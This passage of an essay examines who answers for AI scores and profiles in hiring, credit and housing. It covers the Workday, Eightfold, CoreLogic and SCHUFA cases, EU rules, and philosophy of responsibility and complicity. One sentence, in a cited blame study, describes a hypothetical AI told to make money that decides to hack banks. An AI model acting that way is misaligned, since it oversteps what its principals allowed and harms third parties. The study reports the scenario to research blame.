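In 2025 Mobley asked to bring the age claim together with other applicants over 40 who had been "denied employment recommendations". Workday replied that no such people existed, because it doesn't "recommend, screen out, or otherwise assess or predict applicants' likelihood of success". One of its tools compares the skills in a job advertisement with those in an application and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

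The providers' central claim is that a description of fit isn't advice. Judge Lin provisionally rejected this claim in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). She pointed out that Workday's own website advertised "job recommendations", and that software can take part in a decision without being able to reject anyone automatically. An applicant with a "low" match could therefore count as having been denied a recommendation. She left the parties to work out which ratings are recommendations, for example whether "good" is one or only "strong" is.

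People can join the group if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result wasn't a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or the software rejected them automatically. The group excludes anyone the software sorted only by criteria the employer had chosen, since Workday would then be no different from the spreadsheet. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, and that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

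On 22 June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, although some applicants live outside the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the plaintiffs had alleged a sufficient link to California, because Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Workday argued that an agent's liability must depend on that of its customers. Lin disagreed, relying on a 2023 California Supreme Court ruling about a company that medically screened job applicants. Under that ruling, an agent is directly liable for its "own engagement" in regulated activities on an employer's behalf, so the plaintiffs don't first have to prove that a particular employer broke the law.

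The June ruling also bears on descriptive flags. One plaintiff, who HR Dive reports has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that hiring software can treat medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery as signs of poor health. Lin let that disability claim proceed. Two additions failed because the court hadn't permitted them: a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a theory that Workday is liable for using the same procedures to hire its own staff.

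None of these rulings establishes that Workday's tools discriminated. In 2024 Lin had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true, and the standard for the 2025 ruling was only slightly stricter. CoreLogic won after a trial at which the court heard how landlords used the product, and Workday could still win in the same way by proving that its software only applies what employers ask for. In July 2026 Workday failed to get an immediate appeal on whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports.

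The plaintiffs will also have to prove a disparity without some of the best evidence. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to order Workday to hand over its bias-testing data. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected them. A provider can therefore test its scores for disparities, as Workday says it does, and withhold some of the results from the people it scored.

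### How much weight did the output carry?

The spreadsheet and the automatic rejection are easy cases, but most disputed outputs fall between them. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, proposes that courts ask how much weight an output carries in the decision. A database without scores carries none, so its provider is only selling a tool. A provider whose software rejects people before anyone reads their applications is the employer's agent. If recruiters review a recommendation, the answer depends on what they do with it. If they almost never overrule it, Chang would treat the provider as the employer's agent too.

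Applicants can rarely see what recruiters do, so Chang suggests evidence they could find before a trial. A provider may advertise that its product cuts screening time by a certain percentage, or statistics may show that nobody below a certain score gets an interview. Rejections that arrive faster than a person could read an application also suggest that software made the decision.

One objection to calling such a provider an agent is that in American common law an agent acts under the control of the person it works for, and an employer can't inspect or direct a secret algorithm. Chang answers that the employer only needs a right of control, which it has because it can cancel the contract, switch features off, audit the results or overrule them. This is a reasonable reading of the law, but customers of almost any subscription software can cancel it or switch features off. The control requirement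 therefore does little to distinguish agents from sellers of tools, and the test depends mostly on what the employer has delegated.

How often recruiters overrule an output is also a poor measure of how much it influences them. Suppose software marks 200 of 240 applicants as a "low" match and the recruiter rejects 190 of them. The recruiter has followed the software 95% of the time. If the recruiter would have rejected 180 of the 200 from their CVs alone, the software has made little difference. If the recruiter would have rejected only 100, about 90 more people were rejected because of the software. In the Dane County bail trial, for example, most of the commissioners' decisions matched the system's recommendation even when they hadn't seen it. Courts therefore need to know what recruiters would have decided without the output. Workday's customers can turn its skills matching on and off,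 so comparing their decisions before and after a change might show this.

Chang's test depends on what users do with an output. A bare score that recruiters treat as final would make its provider an agent, while a recommendation that they ignore would not. Removing the advice therefore protects the provider only if it changes how people decide. The test covers employment law, however, and the appeals court in the CoreLogic case was less willing to look past the landlord's formal control. CoreLogic won even though the agent who refused Mikhail Arroyo seems to have relied almost entirely on its report about him.

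A user can also remain in control of a very capable AI system. Chang cites *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case in which ChatGPT gave a journalist false information about a man. The journalist had written the prompt and realised within about 90 minutes that the answer was false, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. On Chang's account, OpenAI hadn't taken over any decision that the journalist would normally make. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download also wouldn't be the agent of an employer who uses it, because the employer hasn't delegated anything to the developer.

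### Suing over the description itself

In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in California in January 2026, the job applicants' lawyers argue that Eightfold's profiles are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 and a similar California law. Carmen Arroyo had asked for her son's file under the same federal act. The lawyers, who include a former head of the EEOC, don't rely on discrimination law, and their argument avoids the question of who decided.

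The 1970 Act covers companies that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others. A report can concern someone's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living", as long as its purpose is to help decide matters such as employment or credit. The definition does not require a recommendation. If a court accepts that Eightfold is such a company, a label like "introvert" could fall under the Act because it describes a person.

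An employer that buys a consumer report must tell the applicant and get permission. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, the employer must give them a copy. The company that wrote the report must take reasonable steps to make it accurate and must investigate if the applicant disputes it. This divides responsibility between the two companies in advance, so applicants don't have to prove which one caused the rejection.

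Chang thinks the lawyers chose this route because Eightfold only makes recommendations for recruiters to review, which would make it harder to call the company an agent. They may also have chosen it because people who sue under the 1970 Act can receive up to $1,000 each for a wilful violation without proving that they lost money or that the software treated any group worse.

However, the Act regulates secrecy and error, not discrimination. An applicant could receive a copy of an accurate profile and still be rejected because the employer prefers traits that are more common among men. The copy might help the applicant notice this, but they would need another law to challenge it.

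### Who enforces the American rules

The US government supported the plaintiffs in the Workday and CoreLogic cases but has since changed sides on disparate impact. In January 2025 the EEOC removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website, and in April President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. In December the Department of Justice repealed its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal funding. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 2026 continued this shift.

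The retreat mainly affects who brings cases. Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination statute, so an executive order can't remove it, and private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still sue. Seyfarth notes that the EEOC hadn't brought any AI case of its own even before the order. But a single applicant can rarely see a pattern across thousands of decisions that an agency with the power to investigate could find. Chang argues that the agency theory will survive because it rests on the word "agent" in the statute, not on the deleted guidance.

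Some states have moved in the opposite direction. California's rules of October 2025 define an agent as someone who acts for an employer to exercise "a function traditionally exercised by the employer", including through an automated system. They also cover software that only helps a person decide, so a profile can fall under them even if it contains no advice. Fellows (2026), in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, warns employers not to treat the Workday case as a problem for providers alone, because employers still make most hiring decisions and are likely to remain targets. Holding the provider liable doesn't release the user. Their contract can also set who pays, so a provider with strong bargaining power may be able to pass much of the cost to its customers.

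### When a credit score is the decision

European data protection law comes closest to treating a description as a decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen*, case C-634/21, a bank refused an applicant a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the applicant a poor score. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and said that its customers, not SCHUFA, make the decisions.

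The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for explicit consent, for contracts that require such a decision and for decisions that a law authorises. People subject to an automated decision can also ask for meaningful information about its logic. SCHUFA, which knew how its score worked, argued that it hadn't decided anything. That argument would have made these rights hard to use, because the bank that had made the decision didn't know how the score worked.

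On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap by holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the user "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. In 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract for about €10 a month, the Court added that people are entitled to an explanation of how the system used their data to reach the result. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must let a court or regulator weigh them against that right.

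Like Chang's test, this one depends on what users actually do with an output. Under either test, a provider that wants to know its legal position has to find out how its customers decide. Suppose SCHUFA sends the same score to two banks. One refuses everyone below a fixed value, while the other considers the score alongside income, savings and a conversation with the applicant. SCHUFA has made an automated decision in the first case and probably not in the second, although it did the same thing in both.

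The ruling doesn't make SCHUFA liable for discrimination. It gives people ways to understand and contest a score, which may reveal discrimination. But a score can comply with the rules on automated decisions and still disadvantage a protected group. Those rules also stop applying to the provider if a bank gives its staff real discretion, and the staff may then act on their own prejudices.

### Why a trait score counts as evaluation in EU law

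The GDPR also uses "evaluate" more broadly than providers do. It defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person". Its examples include analysing or predicting someone's performance at work, reliability, behaviour, health and economic situation. Under this definition, a conscientiousness score is an evaluation even if the provider never indicates whether a high score is good.

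The EU's AI Act adopts the same definition, which matters most for systems that the Act calls high-risk, including those that filter job applications, evaluate candidates and assess creditworthiness. A provider can avoid the classification if its system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for an assessment that someone else will make. Systems with non-evaluative outputs might qualify for this exception, but no system on the high-risk list qualifies if it profiles people.

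The recruiter's system described at the beginning would therefore be high-risk for some outputs but not others. Software that copies job dates from a CV into a table performs a narrow procedural task, and software that translates the CV only prepares for an assessment. A label such as "introvert" or a trait score is profiling, so a system that produces either for recruitment is high-risk even if a person makes every decision. The flag "Gap of 14 months in employment" is harder to classify, because it could be simple arithmetic on two dates or an assessment of the applicant's reliability. New York City draws roughly the same line, between recorded facts and inferred attributes.

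The Act gives duties to both companies. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data for possible bias, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Users must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and tell applicants that it is in use. These rules allow companies to sell such descriptions under certain conditions, unlike the ban on inferring race or religion from biometric data.

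The duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, an applicant in the EU who objects to a trait score has to rely mainly on data protection law and ordinary discrimination law. Discrimination law is usually easier to use against the employer than against the provider.

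The table compares the four main cases. Providers did best where the user had chosen the criteria and the output only reported whether someone met them.

| Case | Output | Who set the criteria | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CFHC v. CoreLogic* | "Record(s) Found" | The landlord, using CoreLogic's categories | CoreLogic not liable after a trial, because it didn't proximately cause the refusal |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Match grades and, allegedly, automatic rejections | Disputed: employers, according to Workday; partly Workday's AI, according to the applicants | Disparate impact claims can proceed against Workday as the employers' agent; no finding yet of discrimination |
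| *Kistler v. Eightfold* | Profiles with labels such as "team player" | Eightfold's AI, according to the applicants | Filed in January 2026 under credit-reporting law; Eightfold disputes the claims |
| *OQ v Land Hessen* (SCHUFA) | Credit score without a recommendation | SCHUFA for the score, the bank for the loan | The score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it |

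## Who ought to answer for the evaluation?

A court can clear a company that still deserves criticism. CoreLogic won because the law required a very direct link between its report and the refusal. That ruling doesn't settle whether CoreLogic should have designed the report differently. The providers' fourth premise, that whoever makes a decision should answer for it, is also a moral claim.

### The case for holding the user responsible

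The best argument for this claim comes from Scantamburlo and colleagues, who point out that people judge predictions and decisions by different standards. A bank can measure the accuracy of a repayment forecast by comparing it with what borrowers later did. But whether the bank was right to refuse a loan depends on its aims and on what the refusal did to the applicant, so the bank has to justify its decision.

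The builder of the model also lacks the knowledge to make the decision well. Let α be the bank's profit if a customer repays, β its loss if the customer defaults, and γ what it could earn by investing the money elsewhere. If *p* is the probability of repayment, the bank gains by lending when *p*α − (1 − *p*)β is greater than γ, that is, when

*p* > (β + γ) / (α + β)

If a bank earns $1,000 when a loan is repaid, loses $9,000 when it isn't, and earns $200 if it doesn't lend, it should lend only when the probability of repayment is above 92%. If it charges more interest and the profit rises to $3,000, the threshold falls to 77%. The provider usually knows none of these amounts.

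A yes-or-no prediction is therefore of little use to the bank. A model built to be right as often as possible would answer "will repay" for anyone with a more than 50% chance of repaying, which is far too low a threshold for this bank. A flag such as "possible false degree" has the same problem if the provider sells it without a probability.

Scantamburlo and colleagues also set out the minimum information that the user and the provider owe each other.

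| The user's aim | What the user must tell the provider | What the provider must supply |
|---|---|---|
| The best result for itself | What to predict | The model, its accuracy, and a way to turn scores into probabilities |
| The best result within a limit on unfairness | What to predict, and which groups to compare | The model, its accuracy, a way to turn scores into probabilities for each group, and the spread of probabilities in each group |

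Users need to know the spread to predict what a threshold will do. In the earlier example of two groups whose average scores differ by 0.3, a recruiter who wanted to interview the top fifth of each group would need thresholds of 0.99 and 0.69. American law forbids employers to set different cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests, but a recruiter looking for a less harmful common threshold needs the same information. A provider that withholds this information can't fairly claim that the recruiter was responsible for fairness.

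Scantamburlo and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the argument. Some philosophers hold that people can wrong others by what they believe about them, not only by what they do. If so, a company that labels an applicant "lazy" because of her dialect may have wronged her even if no recruiter reads the label. The argument also assumes that the user's rule is the user's own, but in the experiments with risk scores, seeing a score changed how people weighed risk.

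### Whose decision is it?

Zeiser separates three meanings of responsibility. Accountability is about whom to blame or punish, answerability about who can explain and justify a decision, and attributability about whose values it expresses. One person is often, but not always, responsible in all three ways. A manager can take the blame for an employee's decision. A recruiter who relied on a system she didn't understand may be unable to justify a rejection and still deserve blame for carelessness.

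Providers usually have accountability in mind when they say that the user decides. Zeiser's argument concerns attributability:

1. A decision is fully someone's own if it reflects value judgements that she understands and endorses.
2. These include judgements about evidence, such as how sure to be before believing something bad about an applicant, and how carefully to check that marginalised groups don't lose out.
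3. The developers of a descriptive system have already made some of these judgements, for example about inductive risk.
4. The user often can't see what they decided, so she can't endorse it.
5. The decision is therefore less fully hers, even though she made it.

One objection is that everyone relies on other people's judgement about evidence. A judge who accepts a laboratory report hasn't chosen the laboratory's standards either. Zeiser agrees that this is unavoidable, but replies that developers make many of their choices by intuition, without the formal methods a scientist would have to follow. That is a difference of degree, and an interviewer's notes can be just as intuitive. Zeiser also treats attributability as a matter of degree and leaves open which decisions need a high degree of it.

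Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't transfer the decision to the provider. The provider never saw the applicant, and its model may have learned from old hiring records a preference that nobody at the company noticed or would defend. A rejection based on that preference may not reflect anyone's considered values. By contrast, a landlord who reads "Muslim" and rejects the applicant has made the decision entirely himself. The providers' fourth premise therefore fits deliberate discrimination best, but leaving out advice does least to prevent that kind of discrimination.

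### Endorse, adjust or abstain

Zeiser considers three ways to give the decision back to the user. The system can let her endorse its values, let her adjust them, or make no value judgements. Each would work for some parts of the recruiter's profiles.

To endorse a conscientiousness score, Susan, the recruiter in Zeiser's example, would have to know what raises and lowers it, not just happen to share the values built into the system. Software can often report which features affected a score, so she might learn that 14 months out of work lowered one applicant's score. She could then ask whether the gap is real and whether it should count against anyone. Only she can answer the second question, because an explanation of what influenced a score doesn't show that the influence was reasonable. This could work for a score built from ten features, but with hundreds of features and 240 applicants,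 she would in practice be endorsing the product manual's summary rather than the individual scores.

Adjusting the system requires less understanding from Susan. If she can set the weight of a career gap to zero, the resulting ranking reflects her choice. Zeiser cites Michal Gal's classification of digital assistants, which runs from those that carry out stated preferences, through those that offer a menu, to those that predict what the user wants. Prediction is the worst of these for attributability, and it is also risky for applicants because a system that learns from Susan's past choices may learn a prejudice that she doesn't know she has and would reject if she saw it written down. A menu at least leaves a record of what she chose, although it would also let a prejudiced recruiter choose weights that exclude women.

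Non-evaluative outputs are supposed to provide one remedy, which is to abstain from evaluation. This works well for job dates copied from a CV but badly for inferred traits such as "conscientious". A sensible product would combine the remedies by copying the recorded facts, letting the recruiter set the thresholds, and either explaining any inferred trait or leaving it out.

### Many hands, and the person nearest the decision

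A real profile may have more contributors than the two parties considered so far. For example, one company trains a language model, another adapts it to infer traits, a third builds the result into a hiring platform, an employer sets the cutoff and a recruiter sends the rejection. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) applies it to machine learning, where bias can enter with the data and grow when developers later choose between models. Companies also reuse general models for purposes the original developers never specified, so the company and the developers can blame each other when the model suits the purpose poorly.

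Nissenbaum described three further barriers to accountability: treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without liability for it. Statistical software makes the first excuse more plausible. A developer that promises 94% accuracy can describe any mistake as one of the expected 6%. An honest applicant whom the software flags for claiming a false degree may be told that the system worked as designed.

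Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm through such a chain as a solvable technical problem. They also draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain themselves to a body that can question and perhaps punish them. The people who must explain need not be the ones who caused the harm, so a provider may have to answer questions about a score simply because nobody else can.

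Without such arrangements, blame tends to fall on the person closest to the failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the person protects the technology's reputation. During the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had misclassified her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled while that software drove. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors didn't charge Uber.

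Certification can build this outcome into a system. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so anything that goes wrong afterwards counts as the pilot's error. A provider has a similar arrangement if it audits only its scores and its contract states that recruiters make every decision. If the scores and the recruiter's decisions together produce discrimination, only the recruiter is left to blame.

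The comparison is limited because a recruiter can open the CV, while the Air France pilots whom Elish also discusses had very little time to understand what was happening. Operators also don't always take the blame. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the technicians couldn't have known, and by the time the public heard of the case, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

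Experiments suggest that people hold a human more responsible when the human's teammate is an AI than when it is another person. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 302 people to imagine that they and a colleague had processed bank loans and that the team had discriminated against applicants. Participants rated their own responsibility at 48 out of 100 if the colleague was an AI and 41 if it was human, although nothing in the story showed who was at fault. Across four experiments the difference ranged from 7 to 14 points, and it also appeared when participants judged somebody else. They seem to have thought the AI had less freedom to act otherwise. The scenarios were imaginary, and participants divided responsibility between teammates without considering the company that sold the AI.

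Other findings are mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one study in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when both had erred, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one party told another to make money, and the second decided to hack banks. Participants blamed the hacker more, whether it was a human or an AI. People who judge this way would blame the recruiter who sends the rejection more than the supplier of the profile. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that people considered decision-makers more responsible when they followed an AI's advice than when they followed a person's, but didn't punish them more.

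Users may also feel responsible when they control very little. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone using software that gave them one, two, four or six possible actions in each emergency. Those with one option felt less responsible for a crash, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering choices that don't matter. A recruiter who can only approve or reject a shortlist may sincerely accept responsibility for it, even though the provider's choices almost entirely determined who is on it.

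### When does supplying a description become complicity?

Holding the user responsible doesn't clear the provider, because two people can be responsible for the same wrong. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Lepora and Goodin argue that there are many ways to be involved in someone else's wrongdoing, some worse than others. Their summary of the book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), defines complicity as a secondary contribution that helps, or could help, cause another person's wrong. Complicity falls between carrying out a wrong together, which makes each person fully responsible for it, and involvement that has no causal effect.

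A web page titled *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* lists factors that affect how blameworthy an accomplice is, including how bad the wrong is, what the accomplice knew, how freely they acted, how central and close their contribution was, and whether they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. A shared purpose isn't necessary, so a company that only wants to sell software can be complicit in persecution it doesn't favour. But Mellema (2016) argues in *Complicity and Moral Accountability* that an accomplice must perform a contributing act, and separates enabling harm from facilitating and condoning it.

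Four questions matter most in judging someone who supplies descriptions. The first is whether they could foresee the misuse. *Dual-use decision making*, an article about research that people can use for good or harm, quotes a rough measure of danger: the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by how bad it is. Suppose a company's tenant reports include an estimate of each applicant's religion, and it sells them to 5,000 landlords who each have 20 applicants a year. If 2% of the landlords want to exclude Muslims and 3% of applicants are Muslim, the company can expect those landlords to reject about 60 people a year for their religion, even though it can't identify which landlords are prejudiced.

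The supplier's responsibility also depends on how easily it could have prevented the discrimination. Deleting the line about religion doesn't hurt honest landlords, because they have no proper use for it. Removing payment records is harder to justify. A prejudiced landlord might use a late payment as a pretext, but honest landlords need the information, and withholding it could lead some to rely on stereotypes instead.

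Suppliers often reply that the user could get the same information elsewhere. If 70% of the prejudiced landlords would have guessed correctly from applicants' names, the religion line adds 18 wrongful rejections a year instead of 60. That reduces the company's contribution but doesn't remove it. And if several companies sell the same line, accepting this excuse would leave none of them with a reason to stop, since each could truthfully say that the harm would happen without it.

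Finally, the supplier's purpose matters. Under the doctrine of double effect, which *Gain-of-Function Research* applies to dangerous biology, an otherwise acceptable act with a foreseen bad effect may be permissible if the bad effect is neither intended nor the means to the good one, and the good outweighs it. Supplying a payment record can pass this test, but supplying the religion line fails because it has no good effect to weigh against the bad. A manufacturer that advertises Uyghur recognition to police is in an even worse position because it is selling the ability to identify Uyghurs.

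### Is every supplier of facts responsible for every use?

These questions could seem to imply that anyone who publishes anything is to blame when others misuse it. A burglar can use a street map, and an employer can use a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age. If suppliers had to answer for every use, they might withhold facts that most people use well.

Scientists have defended themselves in a similar way. The Nobel laureate Roger Guillemin said that the use and misuse of knowledge was "the realm of politicians, engineers and technologists". *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (Thomas Douglas, 2014) examines the view that scientists may ignore how others will probably use their results. Douglas replies that people don't accept this from companies that make weapons, or from companies that make cleaning chemicals also used to produce illegal drugs.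 Such companies can say that they don't intend the misuse and aren't directly responsible for it. This may weaken their duty to consider likely uses, but it doesn't remove it. Douglas thinks the most promising defence is a division of moral labour, in which different people deal with different moral questions, but that even this justifies only a very weak form of the scientists' view.

Providers have a weaker case than scientists for disclaiming responsibility for how others use their work. Knowledge about atoms may be valuable in itself, and nobody could foresee all its uses. A profile of a job applicant has hardly any value except to the recruiter deciding on that applicant, and the provider knows this when it sells the profile.

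The duty to consider likely uses is also less demanding than the objection suggests, because suppliers don't have to refuse whenever misuse is possible. A mapmaker who considers burglary can reasonably conclude that maps help burglars very little and everyone else a great deal. Complicity comes in degrees, so the mapmaker may bear almost no blame while the seller of the religion line bears a lot. Blaming the seller doesn't excuse the landlord, since responsibility isn't a fixed quantity that they have to divide between them.

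The objection is partly right, because providers will remove useful facts to protect themselves if critics count only the harm that a description causes and ignore the harm of leaving it out.

### What each arrangement would require

If users alone are to answer for decisions, providers have to tell them the product's purpose and limits. For example, a provider might state that a score estimates the chance of staying two years in call-centre work, that it is based on records from 2019 to 2024, and that nobody has tested it on managers. Providers should also report error rates for each group at several thresholds, since one overall accuracy figure can hide a large difference between groups. An employer who then uses the score to choose managers should answer for going beyond the stated limits. If the provider stated no limits, or its sales staff recommended the score for choosing managers,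 the provider should answer too.

Disclosure alone would not make the provider answerable for the description. The provider would also have to justify what it chose to predict and the words it used, correct errors that applicants report, and remove details whose main foreseeable use is discrimination. The user would still have to justify the threshold and every departure from it.

If the provider and the employer are both to answer for the outcome, someone has to test the whole chain, from the raw application to the final decision. Neither can do this alone, because the provider has the scores and the employer has the decisions. Many employers are also too small to detect a problem. Suppose one interviews 20 of 100 men and 14 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.7. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. If 50 employers with the same results pooled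 their records, the ratio would still be 0.7, but chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. The provider is usually the only company that could collect those records. It would then need to check whether differences in qualifications explain the gap, and whether a few employers account for most of it.

Under any of these arrangements, the employer should name a person responsible for the threshold who has the authority to change it or stop using the score. Naming a junior recruiter who can do neither would only determine in advance who gets blamed. The person responsible would record why the threshold is 60 and not 50, which mistakes the employer is trying to avoid, how many people from each group the threshold excludes, and when to review it.
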